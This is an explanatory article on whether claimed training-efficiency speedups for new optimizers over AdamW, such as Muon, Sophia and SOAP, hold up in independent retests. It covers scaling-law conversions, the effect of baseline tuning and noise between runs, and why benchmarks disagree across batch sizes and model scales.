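# Do reported training-efficiency gains in machine learning replicate independently?

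## What a training-efficiency gain is and how it is measured

A training-efficiency gain is a reduction in the resources needed to train a machine-learning model to a given level of performance. The resource may be computation, data, elapsed time or money. Gains come from new optimizers (the algorithms that adjust a model during training), changes to a model's architecture, better training data, and new ways of fine-tuning an existing model. Papers usually state a gain as a multiple. A method that is "2× faster" reaches the old method's result with half as much of some resource. To interpret that figure, a reader needs to know which resource was measured and how well the researchers ran the old method.

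### Compute, tokens and loss

Most of the disputed claims concern language models. A language model is a network with adjustable numbers called parameters, and the largest models have trillions of them. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. In each training step, the model makes predictions on a batch of text, and an algorithm called the optimizer adjusts the parameters slightly to improve them.

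Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common approximation is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) use it in *LeRoPE*, a paper on how models keep track of word order. By this formula, a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP to train.

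Validation loss is the model's average prediction error on text held out from training, and lower is better. A loss of 3.0 roughly means that the model gives the correct next token a 5% probability.

Before training starts, researchers choose hyperparameters such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters), the weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) and the batch size. No theory gives the best values exactly, so researchers search for them with trial runs. The baseline, which is the existing method they compare a new one against, has hyperparameters too.

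### Scaling laws and the Chinchilla ratio

Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the loss of Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and compute. A fitted curve of this kind is called a scaling law. The exponents are small. By the figures in *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), doubling the parameters lowers the loss by only about 5%, and halving the loss would take about ten thousand times as many parameters. The exponent for compute is 0.05.

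In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues joined model size and data in one formula, which *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) sets out. With the letters changed to avoid a clash further on, it reads

L(N, D) = E + a/N^p + b/D^q.

E is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain however large the model and the dataset. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a bigger model or train on more tokens, and Hoffmann and colleagues put the best balance at about 20 tokens per parameter. This balance is called a Chinchilla ratio of 1×, after their model, so 8× means 160 tokens per parameter. Developers often go well past 1×. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives 500 to 1,000 tokens per active parameter (a parameter that takes part in processing a given token) as typical for the company's main runs, because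 a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

These curves extrapolate well. *Universal scaling law* (2026) fitted one to a series of small models and to the first 3 of 95 checkpoints of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The fitted curve predicted the large model's final loss to within 0.3%, across a roughly 130-fold range of compute.

### From a difference in loss to a speedup

Two models trained on the same data with different methods end at slightly different losses, and a difference of 0.03 is hard to interpret on its own. A scaling law converts that difference into an amount of data. The procedure described here comes from *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026), which compares optimizers against AdamW, long the default.

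1. Train the baseline at one model size on several data budgets, and fit its loss as L(D) = αD^(−B) + β. With the model size fixed, β takes in everything that more data cannot remove.
2. Train the new method on a budget D_new and record its loss, L_new.
3. Solve the fitted curve for the budget at which the baseline would reach the same loss: D_base = (α / (L_new − β))^(1/B).
4. Divide. The speedup is D_base / D_new.

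If both methods used the same budget, the formula reduces to the ratio of the baseline's reducible loss (L − β) to the new method's, raised to the power 1/B. Suppose the baseline's reducible loss is 1.0 and the exponent B is 0.3. A new method whose loss is lower by 0.03 has a reducible loss of 0.97, and (1/0.97)^(1/0.3) is about 1.11, so the baseline would need about 11% more tokens to match it. If the new method's loss is lower by only 0.02, the baseline would need about 7% more.

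| Drop in loss | Speedup if the baseline's reducible loss is 1.0 | Speedup if it is 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.003 | 1.01× | 1.02× |
| 0.01 | 1.03× | 1.07× |
| 0.02 | 1.07× | 1.15× |
| 0.03 | 1.11× | 1.23× |
| 0.10 | 1.42× | 2.10× |

The right-hand column is not an extreme case, because Wen and colleagues' fit for AdamW has a data exponent of 0.28 and a data-dependent term of about 0.5 at 6 billion tokens.

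### Why small errors matter

Converting a difference in loss into a difference in compute involves dividing by the scaling exponent, which is small, so a small error in loss becomes a much larger error in compute. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that with an exponent of 0.05, a 2% change in loss can mean a 40% change in estimated compute. That figure is a linear approximation, and the exact calculation for a 2% drop gives about 50%. By the same linear rule, the 0.3% forecasting error above, though excellent for a forecast, corresponds to about 6% in compute, which is more than the gain from many published improvements to a model's architecture.

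Tuning errors are the larger danger. Wen and colleagues report how they tuned AdamW for one small model. They doubled the warmup, the opening stretch in which the learning rate climbs to its peak, and then halved the batch size, and the loss fell from 3.298 to 3.263. On the assumptions in the table, that drop of 0.035 is equivalent to a speedup of between 1.13× and 1.27×. A paper that used the first settings as its baseline could report a gain of that size for a new optimizer that was no better than AdamW. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) similarly measures the effect of a badly set learning rate by calculating how many extra tokens the run would need to make up the difference in loss.

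Then there is chance. Two runs with identical settings still differ, because each starts from different random parameters and reads the data in a different order. How much they differ varies a good deal between set-ups:

- *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured a standard deviation of about 0.008 in the loss of a 300-million-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens.
- *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three separate samples of data and found standard deviations between 0.0002 and 0.003.
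- *Straight to Zero* (2025) repeated runs of a 111-million-parameter model with five random seeds and found very little variation, except where a very high learning rate made training unstable.

In the worst of these cases, each run has a standard deviation of 0.008, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.011. In the worked example, that corresponds to a spurious speedup or slowdown of about 4%, so a single pair of runs could not distinguish a 1.04× method from one with no effect. Reflection AI similarly found that a change had to move compute efficiency by more than 5% to be distinguishable from noise (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

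Repeated training runs help show whether a small gain is larger than the variation between runs. Karypis and colleagues claim a gain of only 3.4% for their largest model, which they trained once per method. But at 217 million parameters they ran three seeds per method, and every run of the new method beat every run of the old one.

The same paper also shows that the estimated gain can depend on the irreducible loss, which has to be estimated by fitting a curve to the measured losses. A fit to only a few models estimates it poorly. Karypis and colleagues had five models, and any irreducible loss from 0.3 to 1.0 fitted their baseline with errors below 0.006. Across that range, the implied gain for the largest model ran from 0.98× to 1.12×. Values below 1× cannot be right, because the new method had the lower loss at every size. They therefore took their headline figure from straight lines drawn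 between the measured points. This uncertainty matters little for a claimed gain of 2×, but for a claimed gain of 1.05× the choice of curve can determine whether the method appears to help at all.

### Compute-equivalent gain

The same inversion works with compute on the horizontal axis. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses it to define the compute-equivalent gain. Researchers train a model with compute C and measure its performance, then apply the improvement at the same C and measure again. They then estimate C′, the compute the unimproved method would need to match the second result. The gain is C′/C. Others use near-identical quantities under different names. Microsoft AI calls its version "efficiency gain", Reflection AI uses "compute efficiency", and *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators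 Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) uses "compute multiplier".

The measure can be applied to benchmark scores as well as loss. Davidson and colleagues used it this way for techniques such as teaching a finished model to use a calculator or a web browser. They caution that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the training compute, because extra compute tends to help on all kinds of tasks, while a calculator helps mainly with arithmetic. Many of their figures are lower bounds because they worked from other people's published results. The measure also combines gains from algorithms and data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, counts both as progress because either better algorithms or better training data can lower the compute needed for a given capability.

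The gain may also vary with scale, which a single number cannot show. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the gain as a function of compute.

### Steps, tokens, FLOP, time and money

A speedup in one unit need not be a speedup in another.

The number of training steps is the easiest measure to make look good, because a larger batch can reduce it while the model reads more text in total. Counting tokens avoids this problem but leaves out any arithmetic that a method adds to each step. Muon, a recent optimizer, adds arithmetic because it transforms each matrix of parameters as a whole, whereas AdamW rescales every parameter separately. Wen and colleagues still count tokens because, they argue, good implementations keep the overhead of such optimizers under 10%. This is reasonable for a token speedup of 1.4×, which would still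 be 1.27× after a full 10% overhead, but the same overhead would cancel a token speedup of 1.1×.

Counting floating-point operations (FLOP) captures a new method's overhead, but the measured gain depends on how wasteful the old method was. Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier of 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. It attributes the gain to fewer passes over the data and fewer FLOP per pass. It also notes that the gain would have been 30-fold if AlexNet's creators had stopped training after 62 passes.

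Wall-clock time, the elapsed time of a run on stated hardware, includes delays that FLOP counts leave out, such as chips waiting for data from other chips. Reflection AI reports that its Beam model used 21% of its processors' peak arithmetic rate in steady training, so a method that saves FLOP but lowers that percentage can easily make training take longer. Microsoft AI measured such a case when it compared its model, which alternates ordinary layers with "mixture-of-experts" layers, to a variant that used mixture-of-experts layers throughout. In a mixture-of-experts layer, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. The variant was slightly more efficient in FLOP, at 1.03×, but less efficient in time, at 0.82×, meaning the existing design needed only 82% as long to reach the same loss.

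Developers ultimately care about monetary cost, which papers report less than any other measure. It covers hardware, engineers' time, trial runs for tuning, and using the model after training. Davidson and colleagues describe a technique in which a second model picks the best of 100 candidate answers. Its compute-equivalent gain on a mathematics benchmark is above 26, and preparing it takes about 0.05% of the original training compute. However, each answer then costs 200 times as much to produce.

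### Reruns, retests and adoption

"It replicated" can mean several things, and they carry different weight.

A rerun executes the original authors' code again in the original setting. It can confirm that the code produces the reported numbers, and with several seeds it can rule out a lucky run, but it repeats every flaw in the set-up, including subtle ones. Sophia's inventors, for example, reported that their optimizer gave a 2× speedup over AdamW. According to Wen and colleagues, the inventors had tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but the code they used did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it is with shuffled data. A rerun would have had the same flaw and would probably have reproduced the speedup.

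A retest is an independent comparison with new code, a newly tuned baseline or a new setting. Wen and colleagues retested Sophia and found no significant speedup for models under 0.5 billion parameters. Only a retest can separate a method's merit from the effect of a weak original baseline. However, a failed retest is harder to interpret than a failed rerun, because the retesters may have tuned the new method badly or chosen a setting that does not suit it. Qiu and colleagues suspect that most of the conflicting results on Muon and related methods arise because the studies set hyperparameters differently for larger models. Model size also limits what a retest can establish. Microsoft AI warns that the apparent benefit of an innovation often shrinks as compute grows, and Reflection AI found little signal in models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters, where much academic testing takes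 place.

Adoption in a large production run is a different kind of evidence. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot trained its Kimi K2 model with a variant of Muon, which showed that the optimizer can train a very large model without breaking down and that a company spending its own money thought it worth using. The run did not show how large the gain was, since that would take a second run of the same size with a well-tuned AdamW. Laboratories do measure gains on smaller models first, which amounts to a private retest. But Reflection AI periodically combines many accepted changes before it trains the next size up, so a good result at the larger size is evidence for the combination, not for any single change.

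A lab's decision not to adopt a method is even weaker evidence about whether the method works. Microsoft AI saw some improvement from tokenizers (programs that cut text into tokens) it trained itself, but chose an existing public one because it fit more easily into the company's other tools.

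## Tuned and untuned baselines: new optimizers against AdamW

A developer can swap optimizers without changing the model or the data, so any difference in final loss should come from the optimizer and its settings. The settings account for much of the difference, and most published speedups over AdamW shrank once other researchers tuned AdamW carefully.

### What AdamW and Muon do

At each training step, the computer calculates a gradient, which measures how fast the loss on the current batch would rise if each parameter increased. The simplest optimizer moves each parameter a small distance against its gradient. This works poorly for language models because the gradient from one batch is a noisy estimate and gradients differ by orders of magnitude between parameters, so a step size that suits one parameter is far too large or too small for another.

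AdamW deals with both problems by keeping two running averages for every parameter w with gradient g. Leaving out some minor corrections, Wen and colleagues give its steps as follows:

1. Average the recent gradients: m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g.
2. Average their squares: v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g².
3. Move the parameter: w ← w − η · m/(√v + ε) − ηλw.

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay, β₁ and β₂ set how quickly old gradients fade from the averages, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The division in step 3 evens out the step sizes, so a parameter whose gradient is always 1 and one whose gradient is always 0.001 both move by about η per step. If a gradient keeps changing sign, m stays near zero and the parameter hardly moves.

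Muon applies a similar idea to whole matrices. Most of a Transformer's parameters sit in rectangular matrices, and linear algebra can split any matrix into a set of independent directions, each with a strength (its singular value). For a matrix W with gradient G, Muon's steps are:

1. Accumulate the gradients: M ← βM + G.
2. Look one step ahead: U ← βM + G.
3. Orthogonalize U, which means keeping its directions but setting all their strengths to about 1.
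4. Move the matrix: W ← W − ηsU − ηλW, where s is a fixed factor that depends on the matrix's shape.

An exact version of step 3 would be slow, so Muon approximates it with five rounds of matrix multiplication called the Newton–Schulz iteration. It first scales the matrix so that no strength exceeds 1. Each round then turns a strength x into 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵, using the coefficients in *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026). A direction that starts at 0.1 goes to 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. One that starts at 0.01 ends at 0.70, so the tenfold difference between them has almost disappeared. Muon leaves the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors), the output layer and some smaller parameters to AdamW, so it has two learning rates to tune.

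SOAP, Kron and Shampoo also transform each matrix as a whole, but in different ways. Wen and colleagues call all of these optimizers matrix-based and contrast them with scalar-based ones such as AdamW, which treat each parameter separately.

### Claims of 1.3× to 3×

*Sophia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported that its optimizer reached AdamW's loss in half the steps, compute and wall-clock time on models of 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Many similar claims followed. For those that Wen and colleagues list, the table shows the claimed speedup and the one they measured themselves, counted in tokens.

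| Optimizer | Claimed speedup over AdamW | Retest by Wen and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sophia | 2× | No significant speedup below 0.5 billion parameters |
| MARS | 2× | Under 1.2× on average |
| Cautious AdamW | 2× | Under 1.2× on average |
| SOAP | 1.4× | 1.2× to 1.3× at 0.3 and 0.5 billion |
| Muon | 1.3× at first, later 2× | About 1.3× in small models, about 1.1× at 1.2 billion |
| Block-wise Learning Rate Adam, FOCUS, SWAN, SPlus | 2× each | Not tested |
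| DION | 3× | Not tested |

The 2× figure for Muon comes from Moonshot. *Muon* (2025), a paper on using the optimizer in mixture-of-experts models, reports nearly the same figure, with Muon needing 48 to 52% of AdamW's FLOP to reach the same loss.

### How Wen and colleagues retested them

Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 1 to 8 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. Most of the work was tuning, which they did in three phases.

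In the first phase they tuned every hyperparameter. AdamW had eight, including the learning rate, warmup, weight decay and batch size. They changed one at a time, tried every value on a grid, kept a new value if it lowered the final loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change did. They did this for every optimizer in six settings: the three smaller models at 1×, and the smallest at 2×, 4× and 8×.

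The second phase covered the two middle-sized models at 2×, 4× and 8×. To save compute, Wen and colleagues retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had changed between settings in the first phase. AdamW had four such hyperparameters, and Muon had only the learning rate.

Running this kind of search for every optimizer at 1.2 billion parameters would have taken too much compute. So in the third phase they fitted a curve to the twelve settings they had, predicting each sensitive hyperparameter from model size and data, and used the predicted values. To check this, they ran the full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters and 1×, and the predicted values gave a loss within 0.003 of the best the search found.

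No optimizer exceeded a 1.4× speedup over AdamW. For models up to 520 million parameters, the matrix-based optimizers had speedups of about 1.3×, and the scalar-based ones averaged under 1.2×. Lion and Adam-mini, which save memory, were at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes faster.

Their appendices list every final loss, from which one can work out how far Muon finished below AdamW:

| Parameters | 1× data | 2× | 4× | 8× |
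| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 130 million | 0.065 | 0.040 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| 300 million | 0.040 | 0.023 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| 520 million | 0.037 | 0.021 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 1.2 billion | 0.019 | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.004 |

The gaps narrow from left to right partly because AdamW's curve flattens, so a smaller gap can correspond to as many tokens as before. For models up to 520 million parameters, the speedup of the matrix-based optimizers grew with more data. The decline from top to bottom is more troubling for anyone hoping to use Muon in a large model.

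The bottom right-hand cell also shows how uncertain the 1.1× figure is. A curve through AdamW's four losses at 1.2 billion parameters converts a loss gap of 0.004 into a speedup of 1.10×. A gap of 0.001 would give 1.02×, and a gap of 0.007 would give 1.19×. Muon was ahead of AdamW at all four data budgets, so it probably was better, but these runs do not establish by how much. In that cell, Muon was no longer meaningfully ahead of Nesterov AdamW, a minor variant that adds the look-ahead step (2.748 against 2.749). The lower loss also did not improve results on downstream tests. Averaged over ten benchmarks, the AdamW model scored 67.15, the Muon model 66.98 and the Nesterov AdamW model 66.70.

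Wen and colleagues then fitted a scaling law to each optimizer's 16 losses and extrapolated. They predict that Muon would end with a higher loss than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 1× data. This forecast deserves little weight. With 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens, their two formulas give 2.573 for Muon and 2.571 for AdamW. That difference of 0.002 is smaller than the formulas' average errors on the losses they were fitted to, which are 0.005 and 0.003. The fits also give different irreducible losses, 1.81 for Muon and 1.73 for AdamW, although irreducible loss is supposed to depend on the text and not on the optimizer. The fits do support the claim that Muon's advantage gets small, which later experiments on larger models test directly.

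Some of the shrinkage might come from tuning, because only AdamW had a full search at 1.2 billion parameters. SOAP finished well behind AdamW at 1× data (2.940 against 2.905) but beat it at 2×, 4× and 8×, which looks more like the result of a poorly predicted setting than a real property of SOAP.

Wen and colleagues also report that Muon leads at low data budgets and that SOAP and Kron overtake it at 8× and beyond. The direction is plausible, but the margins are tiny. At 16×, SOAP beat Muon by 0.001 on both models tested, less than the 0.003 improvement they required before accepting a new hyperparameter value. They also write that Nesterov AdamW beat Muon on the smallest model at 16×. Their appendix lists two Muon runs for that setting, and Nesterov AdamW beat only the worse one, which used twice the learning rate of the other.

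### Why the original comparisons gave larger gains

The fault that had the largest effect was an untuned learning rate. OpenAI's 2020 recipe for GPT-3 set a peak learning rate of 0.0006 for a model of about 100 million parameters, and several optimizer papers reused that value for their AdamW baseline. Wen and colleagues found that tuning it could make AdamW up to twice as fast, a speedup as large as those claimed for most of the new optimizers.

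Their searches suggest why a learning rate that is too low goes unnoticed. For the 130-million-parameter model at 1× data, AdamW's final loss was 3.550 at a learning rate of 0.004, 3.529 at 0.008 and 3.538 at 0.016. At 0.032, training collapsed and the loss ended at 7.781. A cautious researcher errs on the low side because too high a rate ruins the run, while too low a rate only wastes some compute. The safe range also changes with model size. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best rate was 0.002, and training collapsed at 0.008, the best rate for the smallest model.

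Researchers also copied hyperparameters from one optimizer to another, which is unfair because the best values differ. Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, Kron with about 0.5 and AdamW with about 0.1. Moonshot's researchers shared settings deliberately, rescaling Muon's updates to about the size of AdamW's so that both could use the same ones, and *Muon* (2025) adopts the same rescaling. According to Wen and colleagues, that transfer works only at fairly low learning rates. Moonshot used 0.0008 to 0.0009 for models of 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters, and AdamW does better with a higher rate. They add that the company Essential AI separately put Muon's advantage in tokens at only 1.1× to 1.2×.

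Comparisons made before the end of training can also mislead. After warmup, the learning rate normally decays towards zero. While it is high, the parameters keep overshooting, and much of the improvement comes only as the rate falls. Optimizers differ in how much they gain during the decay, so their loss curves can cross late, sometimes more than once. Moonshot compared Muon and AdamW on a mixture-of-experts model before the learning rate had fully decayed, which Wen and colleagues think may have favoured Muon considerably. SPlus's developers used a constant learning rate throughout. SWAN's and DION's developers trained for less than 1× Chinchilla, and matrix-based methods may have a larger advantage in runs that short.

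SOAP's developers were among the few to tune their AdamW baseline independently, and the 1.4× speedup they claimed was only slightly above the 1.2× to 1.3× that Wen and colleagues measured. This fits the explanation that poorly tuned baselines inflated the gains reported for other optimizers.

Earlier studies had reported similar findings. Dami Choi and colleagues showed in 2019 that the ranking of optimizers depends on the range of hyperparameter values researchers search. In 2021 Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig re-evaluated then-current optimizers on other kinds of task and, according to Wen and colleagues, found that unequal tuning could account for most of the claimed speedups. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) still lists weak baselines among the field's common faults.

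### The Sophia case

Liu and colleagues, who developed Sophia, tuned AdamW's peak learning rate and compared finished runs, as critics ask. But their code shuffled the data incompletely, which left the data on each machine correlated and undermined the comparison. When Wen and colleagues reproduced the results, they found that the incomplete shuffling made training less stable at high learning rates. AdamW's best rate in that code was under 0.0006, and a careful search would have found that low rate. Liu and colleagues also trained on the Pile, an older dataset of lower quality than current ones, which probably lowered the best rate further.

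With full shuffling, Sophia performed worse than AdamW in the smallest runs and slightly better as the model or the dataset grew. Three of Sophia's five authors, David Hall, Percy Liang and Tengyu Ma, also wrote the retest, so the result is hard to attribute to hostility or to unfamiliarity with the method.

MARS, Cautious AdamW, Block-wise Learning Rate Adam and FOCUS all later claimed 2× gains against a low baseline similar to Sophia's, so these four entries in the table of claims are not independent of the first. The first version of the MARS paper even included a test in which AdamW performed significantly better with its learning rate raised to 0.003.

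### A second benchmark with a different winner

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) ran a comparable study at about the same time, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They used roughly 30,000 GPU-hours to train about 2,900 models, covering four ordinary architectures of 124 to 720 million parameters and a mixture-of-experts model of 520 million. They tuned each optimizer on runs close to 1× Chinchilla and mostly kept those settings for longer runs, but retuned for the smallest model at 16.8 billion tokens.

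Like Wen and colleagues, they found that weight decay matters for every optimizer, that the learning rate has to fall to a very low value by the end of training, and that some methods beat a tuned AdamW. Sophia again did badly. With small batches, it diverged on long runs even at low learning rates. On the 720-million-parameter model, it could beat AdamW in a short run but fell well behind in longer ones.

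Semenov and colleagues also found that changing the training settings reversed a published result. SOAP's developers had used an extra penalty term in the loss, little weight decay, and a learning rate that decayed only to 10% of its peak. When Semenov's group trained a 583-million-parameter model with no penalty term, more weight decay, and a learning rate that decayed to 1% of its peak, AdamW beat SOAP at about 1× Chinchilla. Wen and colleagues, however, found that SOAP beat a tuned AdamW by 0.031 at a similar size, and neither group explains the difference.

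On Muon the two benchmarks disagree openly. Wen and colleagues rank it well above MARS. In Semenov and colleagues' largest runs the winner was AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower average of past gradients to AdamW, and MARS came next. Part of the conflict has a simple source. The original Muon applied no weight decay to its matrices, and in this benchmark it often lost to AdamW. Moonshot's version, which Semenov and colleagues call D-Muon, applies it everywhere and did much better. But D-Muon still finished behind AdEMAMix and MARS at 720 million parameters. (Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix, so their ranking cannot contradict its first place.)

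Wen and colleagues attribute most of what remains to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning on the smallest model with batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, whereas Wen and colleagues' tuned batches were never below 400,000. These choices suited their hardware, since Semenov and colleagues used a few GPUs and Wen and colleagues used 128 of Google's TPU chips, which need large batches to stay busy. Small batches give noisy gradients, so AdEMAMix and MARS, which both work by reducing noise, help more there. Muon is at a disadvantage with small batches. *Spectral Lens* (2026) explains that the noise in a gradient shrinks with the square root of the batch size, and that Muon's orthogonalization gives every direction the same strength, including those that are mostly noise.

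Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, retuned five optimizers at every batch size, with a fixed budget of 1.7 billion tokens. SOAP was best from 128,000 to 1 million tokens per batch, by up to 0.012, but at 2 million it dropped to third, 0.021 behind Shampoo. Muon beat Shampoo by 0.0035 at 512,000 and lost to it by 0.0037 at 2 million. Dang and colleagues also derived two rules from theory for adjusting Muon's hyperparameters, but at 1 million tokens and above, both did worse than leaving the hyperparameters unchanged.

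They also prove that such a reversal can occur in a toy problem even with perfect tuning. The problem is a valley that is steep in one direction and nearly flat in the other, with noisy gradients along the flat one. Plain gradient descent moves slowly along the flat direction. Newton's method divides each step by the curvature, so it moves equally fast in both directions but magnifies the noise in the flat one. With one example per batch, there are many noisy steps and gradient descent does better. Newton's method does better if the whole budget goes into a single batch, because the noise averages out and only one step is available.

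This makes the batch-size explanation credible but does not settle the dispute over Muon. Dang and colleagues tested neither MARS nor AdEMAMix, and they include Kaiyue Wen, first author of the disputed benchmark. Batch size also cannot explain why Muon lost in Semenov and colleagues' 720-million-parameter runs, which used batches of 1 million tokens. Wen and colleagues attribute that result to tuning. They found that learning rates of 0.004 to 0.008 worked best at 520 million parameters, while Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002, carried over from smaller models and not retuned for some optimizers. Semenov and colleagues' own data lend this some support. When they tried five learning rates on their smallest model, D-Muon and SOAP did best at 0.002, the highest of the five, so the best rate may be higher still. Neither benchmark tuned Muon, MARS and AdEMAMix separately at both small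 and large batch sizes, an experiment that would settle the dispute.

### Muon when both sides are tuned

Other researchers have reproduced Muon's gain over AdamW in small models. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) tuned the learning rates separately for each model size and data budget, and Muon beat AdamW by 0.03 to 0.20 on 60-million-parameter models with 20 to 160 tokens per parameter. Akhtar and colleagues tried 23 settings for each optimizer, then ran each optimizer five times from matched starting points. On two language models of 18 and 34 million parameters, Muon had the lower test loss in every pair, by 4.8% and 7.0% on average. Those runs were very short, at around one token per parameter, which favors Muon. In Semenov and colleagues' small-batch tests, D-Muon came first in the shortest run but lost the lead in longer ones.

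However, Akhtar and colleagues found that AdamW did better on both language models when training time was equal. Their Muon code was an unoptimized reference version that processed text at only 38 to 47% of AdamW's speed. Muon's extra arithmetic also slows training far more with models this small and batches of 4,096 tokens than it would in a large run.

They also measured how much a small tuning budget worsens each optimizer's results. With one setting drawn at random from the 23, Muon's loss averaged over the run was 13.7% worse than with its best setting, and AdamW's was 7.5% worse. With the best of ten draws, the gaps fell to 0.7% and 0.1%. Poor tuning can therefore hide a real gain just as easily as it can produce a false one, and someone who retests Muon with only one or two settings will tend to underrate it.

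## Whether optimizer gains last in larger models

In tests by Wen and colleagues, Muon's speedup over a tuned AdamW fell from about 1.3× in small models to about 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters. If that decline continues, the speedup will disappear at the model sizes where companies use most of their compute. But Qiu and colleagues found a steady 1.4× speedup over nearly the same range, and Moonshot reported about 2×.

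Much of the dispute is about hyperparameters. Searching for the best settings for a very large model would take too much computing, so researchers predict them from small models. Essential AI's *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) gives an example with a model of only 3.7 billion parameters. One run took 100 hours on 128 chips, so trying every combination of eight learning rates and eight weight decay values would take nearly 820,000 chip-hours. Muon's advantage over AdamW will seem to shrink as models grow if the predicted settings suit AdamW better, or to last if they suit Muon better.

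### How the best settings change with size

The usual rules come from maximal update parametrization (µP), a theory based on the principle that one training step should change a layer's output by about the same amount however wide the layer is.

Each output of a layer is a weighted sum of its inputs. AdamW moves every weight by about the learning rate η, and these moves tend to line up with the inputs, so their effects add up instead of cancelling. With d_in inputs, each output shifts by about η × d_in. Doubling the layer's width would double this shift, so η has to be halved to keep the shift the same.

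Muon needs a different rule. Its orthogonalized update has a strength of about 1 in every direction, so multiplying a vector by it does not make the vector longer. A vector of d_in inputs, each about 1 in size, has length √d_in. If the layer's output changes by that length, each of the d_out outputs changes by about √(d_in/d_out). To keep this change the same size as the model widens, the learning rate should be proportional to √(d_out/d_in). In a Transformer's hidden layers, both dimensions grow in proportion, so the best rate stays the same.

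This difference causes trouble with weight decay. Each step removes a fraction ηλ of every weight, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight-decay coefficient. Qiu and colleagues found that the best fraction is inversely proportional to width, whichever optimizer they used. With AdamW, η already falls as width grows, so λ can stay fixed. Muon's η does not fall, so a developer who leaves λ unchanged applies eight times too much decay in a model eight times as wide.

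Each block of a Transformer adds its output to a running total, so with more blocks the total changes more per training step. Qiu and colleagues divide each block's output by the number of layers, so Muon's learning rate needs no adjustment for depth. When they carried settings from 3 layers up to 192, this gave lower losses than leaving the outputs undivided.

µP is exact only for infinitely wide networks. As Qiu and colleagues widened their models from 128 to 4,096, the best learning rate for some versions of Shampoo crept upwards. Splitting big matrices into blocks of fixed size mostly cured this. They still advise caution if the width changes more than tenfold, because a larger study of Adam found that µP could set the rate much too high.

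Essential AI rechecks the best settings as the model gets wider. It searches an 8×8 grid of settings on the narrowest model, then repeatedly doubles the width and searches a smaller grid around the last optimum, so each stage takes about the same compute. It found that AdamW's version of µP also works for Muon, with the optimum barely moving between widths. This conflicts with Qiu and colleagues, who call that version incorrect for Muon, though the repeated searches would catch much of any error.

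*Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) retested a variant of Muon that weakens the weight decay as the learning rate falls. The variant's compute speedup was 1.52× when both methods shared one setting, but only 1.03× when each was tuned separately. The shared setting applied far too much decay, and the variant applies about a quarter less over a run, so most of its apparent gain came from being closer to the right amount. The gap between the tuned methods grew from 0.0036 to 0.0051 bits per byte (a measure of loss) as the models grew from 1.9 to 15 million active parameters. Predicting the largest model's weight decay from the two smaller ones raised loss by 0.0014 for ordinary Muon and 0.0020 for the variant, and the larger of these errors is about two-fifths of the gap at that size. These models are tiny, and Xin ran only one seed at the two larger sizes, so the growth of the gap is weak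 evidence about larger models.

### A steady 1.4× up to 1.4 billion parameters

Qiu and colleagues, at New York University, extensively tuned AdamW, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo on a 190-million-parameter model. They then used the rules above to set the hyperparameters for three larger models, which had up to 1.4 billion parameters and were trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo all kept a compute speedup of around 1.4× over AdamW.

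When the learning rate and weight decay were held constant instead, Muon's advantage vanished rapidly as the models grew. Scaling both down with width, which works well for AdamW, left an advantage of less than 1.1× at 1.4 billion parameters. So a wrong scaling rule can produce the kind of decline that Wen and colleagues saw.

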